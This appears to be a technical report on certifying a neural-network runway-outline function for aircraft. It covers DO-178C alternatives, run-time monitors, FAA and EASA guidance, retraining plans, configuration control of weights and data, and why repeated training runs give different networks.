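### Arguing from the Overarching Properties

Engineers from the FAA, NASA and industry developed the Overarching Properties in the second half of the 2010s as a possible alternative to long lists of objectives. Michael Holloway, co-author of the DO-178C reconstruction discussed earlier, was among them. An applicant using this approach would have to show that the product has three properties:

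- Intent: the written definition of what the product should do is correct and complete with respect to what people want from it.
- Correctness: the product does what the definition says under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the definition does not call for has no unacceptable effect.

Nothing here mentions source code, low-level requirements or statement coverage, so a neural network is not excluded from the start. The applicant chooses the evidence and has to explain why it is sufficient. DO-178C never fully explains why the evidence for its own objectives is sufficient.

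For the runway function, intent would require defining an acceptable outline and the runways, light and weather for which the function must produce one. The applicant could support correctness with test results and an argument that the test images represent those conditions. Innocuity is the hardest to show. In ordinary software, an engineer can find a leftover routine and show that nothing calls it. A network may have learned to rely on tyre marks near the threshold, and no separate part of it contains that dependence. The applicant could look for such dependences by testing with altered images, but could hardly show that it had found them all.

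The approach can in principle be used at any software level, but it sets no standard for how much evidence is enough at each level, so the outcome depends heavily on the reviewer. The properties do not appear to be generally accepted as a means of compliance, and an applicant would have to negotiate the whole argument for each project. They are perhaps more useful today for finding gaps in a plan that uses another means of compliance.

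### Limiting the model with a monitor

Another option is to rely less on the model. Developers put a conventional program, called a run-time monitor, between the model and the rest of the aircraft. The monitor checks each output and blocks any that fall outside set limits, and the system may then switch to a simpler backup. ASTM International's standard F3269 describes this kind of architecture. The safety argument depends mostly on the monitor and the backup, so the applicant develops them under DO-178C in the usual way.

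For the runway function, a monitor could use the aircraft's position, its attitude and a runway database to calculate roughly where the runway should appear in the image. If the network's outline is too far from that position, the monitor would remove it from the display. This check is stronger than the comparison in the sign-reading system because it uses a separate source of information about where the runway is. The sign-reading comparison could show only that two networks agreed.

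The network is still needed even though the monitor can calculate the answer with a conventional program, because the monitor's answer can be much rougher. A position estimate that is off by several metres might produce a poor outline but still be good enough to reject one drawn around a taxiway. The monitor cannot catch errors smaller than its own uncertainty, so the safety assessment has to show that those errors are tolerable. It also has to cover the loss of the outline, which might well happen most often in snow or poor light, when the crew would most want it.

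The assurance level that can be reached by using a monitor depends on the function. If the monitor catches every dangerous output and losing the function is harmless, the model may need little assurance of its own. If the aircraft cannot operate safely without the model's output, a monitor that switches the model off is not enough.

A well-designed monitor also reduces the evidence that a team must redo after retraining. The monitor for the runway function does not depend on the network's weights, so most of its evidence carries over from version 1.0 to version 1.1. The team would still have to check how often it blocks the new version. In the sign-reading system, the researchers chose the comparison's 0.32 threshold from the outputs of two specific networks, so anyone who retrained either network would have to justify the threshold again. Dmitriev and colleagues have also considered a monitor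 that records the normal range of activity inside a network and reacts when an input pushes the activity outside that range. Retraining would make the recorded ranges outdated.

| Route | What it demands | Software level | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with an adapted workflow | Ordinary objectives, with the network treated as a design; at Level C, also two dissimilar networks and a comparison | D, or C with the added architecture | Research demonstrations |
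| ED-324/ARP6983 | Objectives for data, training and the trained model | Up to C | Draft |
| Overarching Properties | An argument for intent, correctness and innocuity | No fixed ceiling | No general acceptance |
| Run-time monitor | A conventional program that blocks unsafe outputs, and a safe state or backup | Depends on the monitor and on whether the aircraft can lose the function | Published industry standard; the authority must still agree for each system |

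An applicant can combine these routes. For the runway function, the most convincing plan would probably use DO-178C for the program that does the arithmetic, the draft standard's approach for data and training, and a position-based monitor to protect against large errors.

### What the FAA and EASA say now

The FAA's 2024 roadmap is still the clearest statement of the agency's position. In it, the FAA finds its software guidance inadequate for learned AI and favours an incremental approach and industry consensus standards, which in this case points towards ED-324/ARP6983. The agency has also researched a very similar function. According to Dmitriev and colleagues, it worked with the company Daedalean on a report that assessed the W-shaped process on a neural network for landing guidance.

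*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published in June 2026, reports research done from September 2021 to September 2024 and is not policy. The FAA still appears to have no advisory circular that accepts a method for trained models, so an applicant would negotiate one for its own project. This is usually done through an issue paper, in which the FAA records how it and the applicant will resolve an unusual certification question.

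EASA has gone further towards writing rules. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft for public comment. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. In statements quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency says it would initially limit how critical an AI system can be and would not allow learning during operation. Developers would train offline and release updates through a controlled, documented change process. They would also have to define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the data represents them.

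None of this is settled. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026) gave 2026 as the planned year for that proposal, but it had not appeared by September. Under the terms of reference for this rulemaking, EASA intends to amend all related certification specifications and acceptable means of compliance, so its guidance on DO-178C could eventually change.

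Alongside the rulemaking, EASA publishes concept papers with technical guidance. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which a human may be remote or absent. The runway function involves none of these. In EASA's classification it is Level 1 AI, which assists a person. (These AI levels describe how people and the system share the work, and are separate from software levels A to E.)

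Other authorities have used EASA's work. For example, the UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* refers to EASA's first concept paper. A special condition is a requirement that an authority adds when its existing rules do not cover a novel feature.

### Adapt the old standard or write a new one?

Dmitriev and colleagues argued for adapting existing standards partly because a new one takes time to develop, and the delays to ED-324/ARP6983 have proved them right on that point. Their approach also keeps a standard that engineers and authorities know well. For a Level D function, it is hard to see what a new standard would add to the objectives that already apply to any other software.

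The joint committee argues that the gap is more basic, because existing standards assume that people design software from knowledge and that other people can read and audit the result, while training uses data to produce a design that nobody can read or trace to functional needs. The committee leaves the surrounding system standards in place, and conventional software remains under DO-178C, so the dispute is about the model and its data.

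The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that authorities must certify AI to the same standards as any other aircraft system. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses and rejects the idea that the label "AI" justifies less control or understanding. If "the same standards" means the same objectives, most neural networks would fail to meet them at Level C. If it means the same level of safety, a new standard could satisfy the association, but only if the evidence it requires is as strong as the evidence it replaces.

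The Level C study by Dmitriev and colleagues gives some reason for caution. It compared DO-178C's objectives with EASA's 2023 guidance and found no counterpart for several of them, including correct test procedures and the traceability of low-level requirements. Some omissions are sensible because nobody could meet the requirement. But test procedures for a model can be wrong, as they can for any software, and a new standard should not lose that check by accident. The new standard will also start without the decades of experience that make people trust DO-178C, which is a good reason for the committee to stop at Level C.

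The committee has the stronger argument at Level C. The adapted workflow handles the hardest objectives by adding a second network, but it includes relatively little on whether the data is good enough, even though the data determines what both networks learn. A new standard can focus on data. That does not help an applicant who needs an answer this month, so the plan for the runway function will have to address data quality itself.

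### What the PSAC should say about retraining

DO-178C lets applicants describe matters that the standard does not address as additional considerations in their plans, and Dmitriev and colleagues recommend doing so for the problems specific to machine learning. Retraining belongs among these considerations from the first version, even if the applicant has no immediate plan to retrain.

The PSAC should state that the weights stay fixed after release and what the applicant may change under the agreed procedure. For the runway function, the applicant could reasonably be limited to using new training images from operating conditions already listed in the plan. The camera, the network's architecture, the training procedure and the program that does the arithmetic would stay the same. Any other change would need a revised plan before training starts.

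The list of operating conditions determines whether a change corrects a fault or extends the function. If snow was on the list for version 1.0 and the network handled it badly, version 1.1 corrects a fault. If snow was not on the list, version 1.1 extends the function to new weather, and the system engineers have to review the safety assessment again. The applicant might add the same 10,000 images in both cases, so the training records alone would not show which kind of change it was.

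The plan should also require the team to set a separate pass mark for each condition before training the model. A single average would let an improvement on snow hide a loss on dry asphalt. By the formula given earlier, the team needs 299 independent test cases without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of outlines on snow are unacceptable. Frames from the same approach are not independent, because they show the same runway in the same light, so 300 of them are closer to one case than to 300.

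The developers should not see the final test images while they are still choosing between models. Once they have studied the failures on those images, the images become development data and the team needs new ones for the next round. The plan should require the applicant to record every candidate it scores on the final test, so that the team cannot keep only the winner's record. It should also require a comparison with the version in service and specify what happens if the new version fails. Normally, the existing version will stay on the aircraft.

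If the design includes a monitor, then after each retraining the team must check the monitor's thresholds and how often it blocks outputs. If the design uses two networks, the applicant must also collect new data separately for each one. The sign-reading study required separate data for each network, and adding the same snow images to both datasets would weaken the independence that justified the design.

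In the PSAC for the runway function, the core of this could be quite short:

> The weights remain fixed after release. The applicant may retrain the network on additional images from the operating conditions listed in this plan. Before training, the applicant will record a pass mark for each condition and set aside test images that the developers have not seen. The applicant will record every candidate model it scores on those images and compare the selected model with the version in service. Any change to the listed conditions, camera, architecture, training procedure or pass marks requires the authority's agreement to a revised plan before training begins.

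If the authority agreed to this text, it would settle which evidence the applicant must provide for version 1.1, but it would not approve that version in advance. When the new weights arrive, the applicant and the authority could then discuss the results instead of the method.

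## Deciding which items to place under control

The retraining clause in the PSAC works only if the applicant can later show what architecture, training procedure and test images were used for version 1.0. The team therefore has to decide what the baseline will include before setting it. This is fairly routine for conventional software, because the team controls the documents, code, tests and tools. A model also depends on items that DO-178C has no term for, which developers can easily overlook because these items never leave the training computers.

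A practical way to draw up the list of controlled items is to imagine each candidate item missing five years after release and work out what the company could no longer investigate or repair.

### What runs on the aircraft

The weights are the obvious item to place under control. Without the exact file, the company cannot investigate a bad outline from version 1.0, and retraining might produce a slightly different network.

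The weights file is useless without the architecture, meaning the network's layers and the order of its arithmetic. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates a helicopter's take-off weight from 14 flight measurements. Its weights file is a plain sequence of arrays, and a separate interface document gives the dimensions of each array. Someone with only the file would have a long row of numbers and no way to tell which inputs they multiply.

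Pre-processing is easier to forget. The helicopter network expects every measurement on a scale from 0 to 1. If the altitude limits are 0 and 6,000 metres, the program converts 3,000 metres to 0.5. If an engineer later raises the upper limit to 8,000 metres without retraining the network, the program converts 3,000 metres to 0.375, which the network learned to associate with 2,250 metres. The estimate could be badly wrong even though the weights are unchanged. Post-processing needs the same control. In the runway function, it might include the confidence threshold below which the display shows no outline.

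Conversion tools and the target hardware belong on the list because the software that trains a network is rarely suitable for an aircraft, so other tools export the trained network, generate code from it and compile that code for the aircraft's processor. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, tested the effect of these steps on a similar helicopter network. They calculated that the performance requirements would be in doubt if conversion shifted the network's output by more than 0.008. With 32-bit numbers on an avionics processor, the largest shift was under one millionth. They also tried two 16-bit number formats on an ordinary server. One shifted the output by up to 0.003 and passed, while the other shifted it by 0.02 and failed, so an entry that reads only "16-bit" would not be precise enough.

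They also had to edit each exported file before the code generators would accept it. If a company loses the script that made such edits, it may still have the trained network and the flight code, but it will struggle to show that the code came from the network.

### What produced and tested the weights

The training program and its settings, which include the step size, the number of images in each batch and the stopping rule, determine how the network learned. The applicant has promised in the PSAC to use the same training procedure for version 1.1, and nobody can check that promise without the settings. Random seeds start a program's random-number generator, so they determine the initial weights and the order of the images. Without them, it is harder to tell whether two training runs differ because of the data or because of chance. Even a complete set of these items may not recreate the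 weights exactly, which is another reason to keep the weights file.

The team should keep the original camera images as well as the cropped and resized training copies, because it would need the originals to remake the copies if the resizing program had a bug. Each image also needs a record of its place, time and weather. *Final Report AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) retells a well-known story, possibly apocryphal, about a network that learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. It did well in testing but badly in the field, because the enemy tanks had been photographed on overcast days and the friendly ones on sunny days. A team that has recorded the weather can look for this kind of pattern.

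The marked outlines (the labels) should be a separate item because people revise them more often than they revise the images. If the team finds that some outlines follow a snowbank and keeps only the corrected set, it cannot tell which versions of the network were trained on the wrong edge.

The data split is the list that assigns each image to training, model selection, or the final test. Without it, the applicant cannot show that the network never trained on its test images. All frames from one approach should be in the same set, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

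The definition of operating conditions determines where the test score applies. For the helicopter network, it sets limits on each of the 14 measurements, and the software has to mark an estimate as invalid when the inputs fall outside the definition. For the runway function, it would specify whether the conditions for version 1.0 included snow. The final test set should include the images, their correct outlines, the pass marks and the program that calculates the score. Without all of these, the applicant cannot compare version 1.1 fairly with version 1.0.

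### Fitting the list into DO-178C

Most of these items have a natural place among the life-cycle data that DO-178C already defines.

| Item | Nearest DO-178C data |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Design description |
| Pre-processing, network arithmetic and post-processing | Source code and executable object code |
| Weights | Parameter data item file, or part of the executable object code |
| Operating conditions and pass marks | Software requirements data |
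| Test images, correct outlines and scoring program | Software verification cases and procedures |
| Training software, conversion tools, compiler and test computer | Software Life Cycle Environment Configuration Index |
| Links between requirements, design, code and tests | Trace data |
| Training images, outlines, data split, settings and seeds | No direct counterpart |

Training data does not fit well in either the product's configuration index or the one for its tools. It most resembles source code, because the training program turns images into weights somewhat as a compiler turns source code into an executable. The applicant should therefore list the data in the Software Configuration Index and extend the trace data with a link from each weights file to the exact data set used to train it. Without the data, the index entry for version 1.1 would show a new weights file but not the 10,000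 snow images that were the reason for the change.

### Are the weights a parameter data item?

The table does not specify how to classify the weights. Parameter data does not change the executable code, and DO-178C lets a team verify it separately under certain conditions. If the weights qualify for separate verification, the applicant could replace version 1.0's weights with version 1.1's without changing the verification evidence for the code.

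The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group set up by RTCA and EUROCAE, has published informal advice on which items usually belong under control. Its *FTP1000 Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020) gives the example of a Level A engine control. Each unit has a pressure sensor that needs calibration, so the factory loads a table of corrections for that unit. The software requirements fix the size of the table and the range of its values, and the factory checks each table during acceptance testing. The Software Configuration Index does not list the tables because there could be thousands of different ones.

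The runway weights differ because they are the same on every aircraft and exist before approval. They are closer to another of the Forum's examples, a file that defines the data passing between components on a data bus. Developers complete this file before certification, and changing it requires a change impact analysis, new verification and recertification. Version 1.1 of the weights would still need approval even if they were called a parameter data item.

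Section 6.6 of DO-178C sets four conditions for verifying parameter data separately:

- The team has tested the executable code and shown that it correctly handles files with the permitted structure and attributes.
- The code is robust with respect to the file's structure and attributes.
- The team can verify all the behaviour of the code that results from the file's contents.
- The structure of the life-cycle data lets the team manage the parameter data separately.

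Valot and colleagues make the case for using this classification. The weights are pure data, they argue, and will probably change more often than the algorithm that reads them. Their design concentrates on the second and fourth conditions. To show that the code is robust, they need to know that no permitted weights file could make its arithmetic overflow. For inputs $x_j$ between 0 and 1 and weights $w_j$, the size of a weighted sum has a simple limit:

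$$\Big|\sum_j w_j x_j\Big| \le \sum_j |w_j|$$

They set a ceiling on the right-hand side and replaced functions inside the network that could let values grow without limit. They then used a formal method to track the possible ranges through the layers and confirm that every value would fit the chosen number format. A new weights file only needs to be checked to confirm that it does not exceed the ceiling. Before using the weights, the aircraft's computer also verifies a checksum, a short number calculated from the file to detect corruption.

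The ceiling comes from the network's weights before training. The researchers justify this by noting that training usually keeps the weights near their starting values and that common settings tend to shrink them. That is reasonable, but a retrained network could still exceed the ceiling, and the team would then have to re-examine the evidence for the code. The FAA guide calls for a process for deciding when new parameter data requires the developer to verify or modify the code again, and a numerical ceiling is a good basis for one.

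Dmitriev and colleagues reject the classification because of the third condition. They consider it practical to verify all the resulting behaviour for a small, simple set of parameters, but impossible for a large network that nobody can understand. An engineer can compare an entry in the pressure table with a measurement, but an individual network weight has no meaning on its own, and no independent source gives its correct value.

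The Forum for Aeronautical Software's 2022 paper on Table A-5 gives the full wording of two verification objectives, which makes this difficulty clearer. At Level D and above, the team must show that each element of a parameter file has the correct value, is consistent with the other elements and has the attributes given in the requirements. At Level C and above, it must also show that verification covered every element. The Forum compares this second objective to structural coverage for code.

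As with statement coverage, a single photograph would cover practically all the runway network's weights. A weight's "correct value" can only mean the value that training produced, which a file comparison can confirm. An applicant could therefore claim to meet both objectives with one photograph and a checksum. These checks would show that the aircraft has the intended weights, but not that the network can find runways.

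According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, if a tool fills in a parameter file and nobody verifies the file against those two objectives, the tool needs qualification under the criterion for tools that could introduce an error into the airborne software. Here the tool is the training program. Qualifying a large training framework would be a major project, and even a flawless framework would not correct badly drawn outlines in the training data.

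The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Valot and colleagues check the weights file by its checksum and ceiling, but they rely on tests of the complete model, with the weights and algorithm together, to show that the network works. On 2,110 samples, the average error was 1.9% of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight, against a limit of 3%.

The sensible course for the runway function is to manage the weights separately but verify them together with the code. The applicant would give the weights their own identifier, version and checksum, and would not claim separate verification in the PSAC. After retraining, the team could reuse the evidence about overflow, memory and execution time if the new weights stayed within the agreed limits, but it would have to produce the evidence about the outlines again.

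The applicant should also load the weights as a separate file. The helicopter study appears to link them into the final executable, so every retraining creates a new executable file. That fits poorly with a definition that requires the executable code to stay unmodified.

Whichever form the file takes, the plans have to cover its software level, how the team will develop, verify and modify it, and how the team will control its loading and compatibility. These last two need particular attention because version 1.1's weights have the same dimensions as version 1.0's, so a program with the wrong image scaling would load them without an error message. The applicant therefore needs a list of permitted combinations of program, weights and hardware.

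### What the draft standard and EASA's texts ask for

In their presentation on the draft standard, SAE International and EUROCAE divide ML constituents, the draft's units of assurance, into two categories. A category 1 constituent contains whole software or hardware items, while a category 2 constituent is only part of an item that also contains conventional code.

The constituent's category affects how many items change when the network is retrained. If the runway network and its image processing have their own computer and software, the constituent is category 1, and the applicant can update its items without changing the version of the display software. If the network is one function inside the display program, the constituent is category 2. New weights then require a new version of the item that contains the program, and the applicant has to account for the conventional code as well as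 the weights. This is another reason to keep the weights in their own file.

The draft also requires a model description, which, Valot and colleagues explain, records both the model's design and its final configuration. It must unambiguously define every operation and the rules for combining them, so that engineers can write the flight code from it. It leaves out matters that concern only training, such as the step size and the error function. A team that controlled only the model description would therefore lose most of the history of the weights.

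The 2025 study bases this description on the open file format ONNX. An ONNX file contains the weights, the graph of operations and the version of the operation definitions that the graph uses. The format is convenient, but the study found that some of those definitions lack critical details. The same researchers' 2026 work still uses ONNX to pass the model from the training team to the software team, but does not put it on the aircraft because it considers such formats too complex to convert and unsuitable for long-term support.

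The configuration management section of EASA's concept paper on machine learning applies the usual duties, such as identification, versioning and change control, to the life-cycle data of the AI constituent. It also treats the data sets, and the tools that transformed them, as configuration items, which fills the largest gap in DO-178C's list. The paper is guidance, but EASA is basing the new rules on its second issue. Those rules would cover systems that assist a person, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, so they would probably apply to the runway function. EASA's 2026 summary for other authorities again includes data management and configuration control in the evidence for AI assurance.

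Industry had reached much the same view by 2020. Redman and colleagues reported on a project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA. One of the project's main findings was that developers need to manage the data behind a machine-learning system properly. Few dispute this principle, but the practical difficulty is deciding when a data set has changed.

### When a data set becomes a new data set

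The safest rule is that any change makes a new version. For example, if an engineer corrects an outline on training image 48,113 that runs along a taxiway, the outlines move from version 1.3 to 1.4, and the data set that contains them also gets a new version. The weights of runway version 1.0 stay linked to the old, uncorrected data set because the network was trained on it.

Even small corrections to the training images need a record, because without one nobody can later tell whether people corrected one outline or five thousand. This is true even though correcting a single outline would probably make no visible difference to a retrained network, since each image supplies only one of the 200,000 terms in the training error.

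With 299 independent cases in the final test set and no failures allowed, redrawing one outline can turn a fail into a pass. The correction may be justified, since people sometimes mark images wrongly, but it should still go through change review, and the person who redraws the outline should not have seen the network's version.

The team can store each of the 200,000 images once and keep a manifest for each version of the data set, rather than copying the images every time. The manifest is a text file listing each image, its outline and its place in the data split. If the company later has to delete an image, perhaps because a licence has expired, the old manifest should keep its entry and note the reason. Otherwise, a reader could conclude that version 1.0 was never trained on that image.

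### The list for runway version 1.0

A manifest also needs to show that the files have not changed. The usual method is a hash, a fixed-length number that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and the chance that two different files share a hash by accident is about one in $10^{77}$. If the manifest includes the hash of every image and outline, one hash of the manifest identifies the entire data set.

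The applicant's list might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to their first eight characters:

| Item | Identifier | Version | Hash | Proposed category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | RWY-WGT | 1.0 | 3f9ac21e | CC1 |
| Architecture description | RWY-ARC | 1.0 | b07d5e94 | CC1 |
| Flight program, with pre- and post-processing | RWY-SW | 1.2 | 91c4f03a | CC1 |
| Operating conditions and pass marks | RWY-OPC | 1.1 | 5ae8172d | CC1 |
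| Original training images, with place, time and weather | RWY-IMG | 1.0 | e62b90c7 | CC2 |
| Marked outlines | RWY-OUT | 1.3 | 0d71ab58 | CC1 |
| Data-set manifest, with data split | RWY-DAT | 1.4 | c8354f16 | CC1 |
| Training program, settings and seeds | RWY-TRN | 2.1 | 748be0d3 | CC1 |
| Final test images, outlines and scoring program | RWY-TST | 1.0 | af196c82 | CC1 |
| Conversion tools and compiler, with options | RWY-ENV | 1.1 | 26d0f7b9 | CC1 |
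| Target computer | RWY-HW | Revision C | None; part number | Under the hardware process |

The version numbers differ because the items change at different times. "Runway version 1.0" is the name of this combination, which should be recorded in the Software Configuration Index. The original images can be CC2 because, like test results, they are original recordings that nobody should edit. The final test set is CC1, even though Level C would allow CC2.

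A hash identifies a weights file but gives no information about how the network behaves. Two files with different hashes can describe the same network. In many networks, a developer could reorder the units within a layer, rearrange the matching weights and get the same outputs apart from rounding. A layer of 64 units has $64!$ possible orders, or about $10^{89}$. A reviewer also can't judge the size of a change by comparing hashes, because altering the last digit of one weight and retraining on a different set of airports would both produce an unrelated hash.

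Identical hashes do not guarantee identical outputs. Valot and colleagues ran the same 32-bit network on the same model of processor with two compilers, so the hash of the weights file would have matched in both cases. Code from one compiler reproduced the trained network's outputs exactly. Code from the other did so only after the team switched on a strict arithmetic setting, because that compiler had combined multiplications and additions into single instructions that round differently.

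The applicant should store some reference images and the outlines that the trained network drew on them. After every build, the team can run the flight program on these images on the target computer and compare its outlines with the stored ones. If they match, the flight program reproduces the trained network's output on those images, including its errors.

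## Setting a baseline that can be rebuilt

The reference images let the team check that the flight program behaves like the trained network, but not whether the applicant could produce that network again. DO-178C expects an applicant to keep what it needs to duplicate, regenerate, retest or modify its software, and regeneration is the hardest of these for a trained model.

### Rebuilding compiled code

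Regenerating compiled code is fairly routine. An engineer installs the listed compiler on a clean computer, builds the flight program from its archived source with the listed options, and compares the hash of the result with that of the released file. The compiler follows fixed rules, so the hashes should match. If they differ, the cause is usually something ordinary, such as a build date inside the file or an updated library.

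A rebuild that matches the released file is useful even if nobody loses that file. The match shows that the code on the aircraft came from the archived source, so the reviews of that source apply to that code. It also means that when the company later edits one line and rebuilds, any difference in the executable comes from the edit, not from a changed compiler.

The applicant could try the same test on training by running it again with the archived images, outlines, program, settings and seeds, then comparing the hash of the new weights with the old. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) reports that logistic regression and support vector machines, two older methods, train deterministically once the training set is fixed, so they pass easily. The test is harder to pass for deep networks like the runway finder, because their training is not deterministic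 under the same conditions.

### Why a second run gives different weights

The recorded seeds should fix the initial weights and the order of the images, but only if the rebuild uses the same kind of processor as the original run. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, point out that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU generate three different random sequences from the same seed. The order of the data can also change with the number of machines used for training.

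The arithmetic is a less obvious cause. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation, so the order of an addition can affect the answer. In double precision, the common 64-bit format:

$$(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 \;\to\; 0.30000000000000004 + 0.3 \;\to\; 0.6000000000000001$$

$$0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) \;\to\; 0.1 + 0.5 \;\to\; 0.6$$

The two results differ by $2^{-53}$, or about $10^{-16}$. Networks usually train with numbers of 32 bits or fewer. A 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits, compared with 53 in double precision, so its rounding errors are about $2^{29}$, or 500 million, times larger.

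A GPU splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes. Some operations add the partial sums in the order the lanes finish, which can vary between runs on the same machine. The software may also choose between several methods for the same operation by timing them (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *CertiSum*). A library update or a new GPU can therefore change the order of the additions even if the training program stays the same. Processors also differ in whether they keep numbers very close to zero or replace them with zero.

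### How a rounding error becomes a different network

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a tiny difference in one step changes the gradient in the next. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all randomness from training, so that two copies of a network would finish identical unless disturbed, and then disturbed one copy at a chosen moment. In a small image classifier, changing a single weight at the start was enough to lead the copies to different solutions. The researchers judged the solutions to be different because the training error rose along the straight line from one final set of weights to the other.

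The copies might still have been one network with its units in a different order. Kwok and colleagues tried to match up the units, and the rise in error remained. They could not rule out that a better matching method would remove it, but the copies had probably learned different functions.

The sensitivity faded quickly during training. The same disturbance had much less effect when the researchers applied it just 0.5% of the way through, and after the halfway point only very large disturbances mattered. The gap between the copies did not grow exponentially, although the paper's title might suggest it did. Networks that started from pre-trained weights were orders of magnitude more stable, but longer pre-training made some language models less stable. If the applicant started the runway network from a controlled, pre-trained file, repeated runs would probably be more alike, but they would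 still not be identical.

### How much repeated runs vary

The largest recent experiment on seeds is by Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*. They took 186 combinations of model and task, in image classification and forecasting, and trained each one 100 times. The data, software and type of GPU stayed the same, and a deterministic mode kept the arithmetic in order, so only the seed changed. These are some of their image results:

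| Network | Images | Mean accuracy | Gap between best and worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | 93.56% | 1.03 points |
| ResNet56 | CIFAR-10 | 92.05% | 3.19 points |
| ResNet101 | Oxford Flowers (102 kinds of flower) | 81% | 9.02 points |
| ViT-B-16, pre-trained | Oxford Flowers | 99.56% | 0.88 points |

The best ResNet56 run classified 319 more of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly than the worst. Five runs were unusually bad, and none was unusually good. A team that trains a network once cannot tell whether its run was typical.

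Fixing the seed does not necessarily remove the spread between training runs. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020), researchers trained a network 50 times with one seed and 50 times with different seeds. GPU arithmetic accounted for 74% to 87% of the standard deviation in the scores. In *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026), reruns of a model that chooses investments, all with the same seed, device and starting weights, covered about 70% of the range of results from 100 different seeds. That model learns from the consequences of its own choices, so a small change also alters its later training data. The runway network trains on fixed images, so its reruns should vary less.

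Removing one cause may not help much while others remain. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compared language models that differed only in their initial weights, only in their data order, or in both. The standard deviations of the final error were 0.0076, 0.0072 and 0.0082. If the two causes simply added up as independent effects, the last figure would be about

$$\sqrt{0.0076^2 + 0.0072^2} \approx 0.0105$$

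Each group had only five models, so these estimates are rough, but they suggest that either cause alone produces most of the spread. Coakley and Gundersen cite earlier work by Summers and Dinneen that reached the same conclusion.

Changing the hardware has a similar effect. Rhyner and colleagues trained a language model on two GPUs, repeated the run and got bit-for-bit identical results. When they used four GPUs and changed nothing else, the training error followed a different path. Splitting the model across four GPUs also changed some of its outputs before any training, and it changed 18 times as many with a 4-bit number format as with the usual 16-bit one.

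The variation is often much larger for subgroups than for the overall score. In *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*, Shkolnikov (2026) trained a network to recognise heart rhythms, repeating the training with 20 different seeds. He scored each run by how often it ranked a recording with a given rhythm above one without it. The average over all rhythms varied by 4.1 percentage points, but the score for one rare rhythm ranged from 76.6% to 96.9%. Only 14 test recordings had that rhythm, so ranking two or three of them differently could change the score substantially. But every run was tested on the same 14 recordings, so the differences came from the networks. Earlier work by Pham and colleagues, summarised by Coakley and Gundersen, found that hardware and software effects alone could change overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and accuracy for a single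 class by up to 52.4%.

Suppose the applicant trains the runway network twice and tests both versions on 5,000 images, 200 of which show snow. Each version draws 100 unacceptable outlines, so both score 98%. The first fails on 10 of the snow images and the second fails on 30, so they score 95% and 85% on snow. If the applicant lost the first version's file and replaced it with the second's, the overall score would stay the same.

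*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found that the results of formal checks also vary greatly between seeds. It measured the share of inputs with a proof that small changes to the input cannot change the network's answer. Because this share varied so much, a proof about one set of weights is weak evidence about the next set.

### Running a frozen model is easier to repeat

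All this variation comes from training. Once the weights are fixed, the runway function draws no random numbers and updates nothing. If the program performs the same operations in the same order on the same processor, the same pixels always produce the same outline.

The applicant still has to ensure that order stays the same. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements on a language model with fixed weights, whose accuracy varied by up to nine percentage points with the number of GPUs, their generation and the number of requests processed together. Language models are especially sensitive to such changes because each word they produce affects the next. A runway function could have a milder version of the problem if its library timed several methods at start-up and chose the fastest, because the choice might differ between aircraft. The applicant should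 fix that choice in the build.

Making the aircraft's computer match the training computer is harder. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) describes the aim of the draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 as reproducing the trained model's execution exactly on the target. According to Valot and colleagues, the model's description must then specify the mathematical formula, the number format, the order of every elementary operation, and the particular hardware instructions assigned to each operation.

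Their alternative is to allow a bounded difference. If the trained network's average error is $E_1$ and conversion shifts no output by more than $\varepsilon$, the average error $E_2$ on the aircraft satisfies

$$E_2 \le E_1 + \varepsilon$$

In their helicopter example, $E_1$ was 0.053 and the limit was 0.07, so this measure alone would allow a shift of 0.017. They repeated the calculation for every performance measure, and the strictest gave the limit of 0.008 mentioned earlier. A small shift at conversion is much easier to justify than a difference between two training runs, because engineers can measure it directly and it cannot grow through thousands of further training steps.

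### Three policies for the baseline

**An applicant can make training reproducible bit for bit.** On one unchanged computer, this can slow training only slightly. Rhyner and colleagues list a large training system with a reported slowdown of 2%. However, the deterministic mode in PyTorch, a common training framework, covers only one release on one platform, and it stops with an error if an operation has no deterministic version. The applicant would have to preserve a working training computer, probably with spares, for as long as it wanted to be able to repeat the run.

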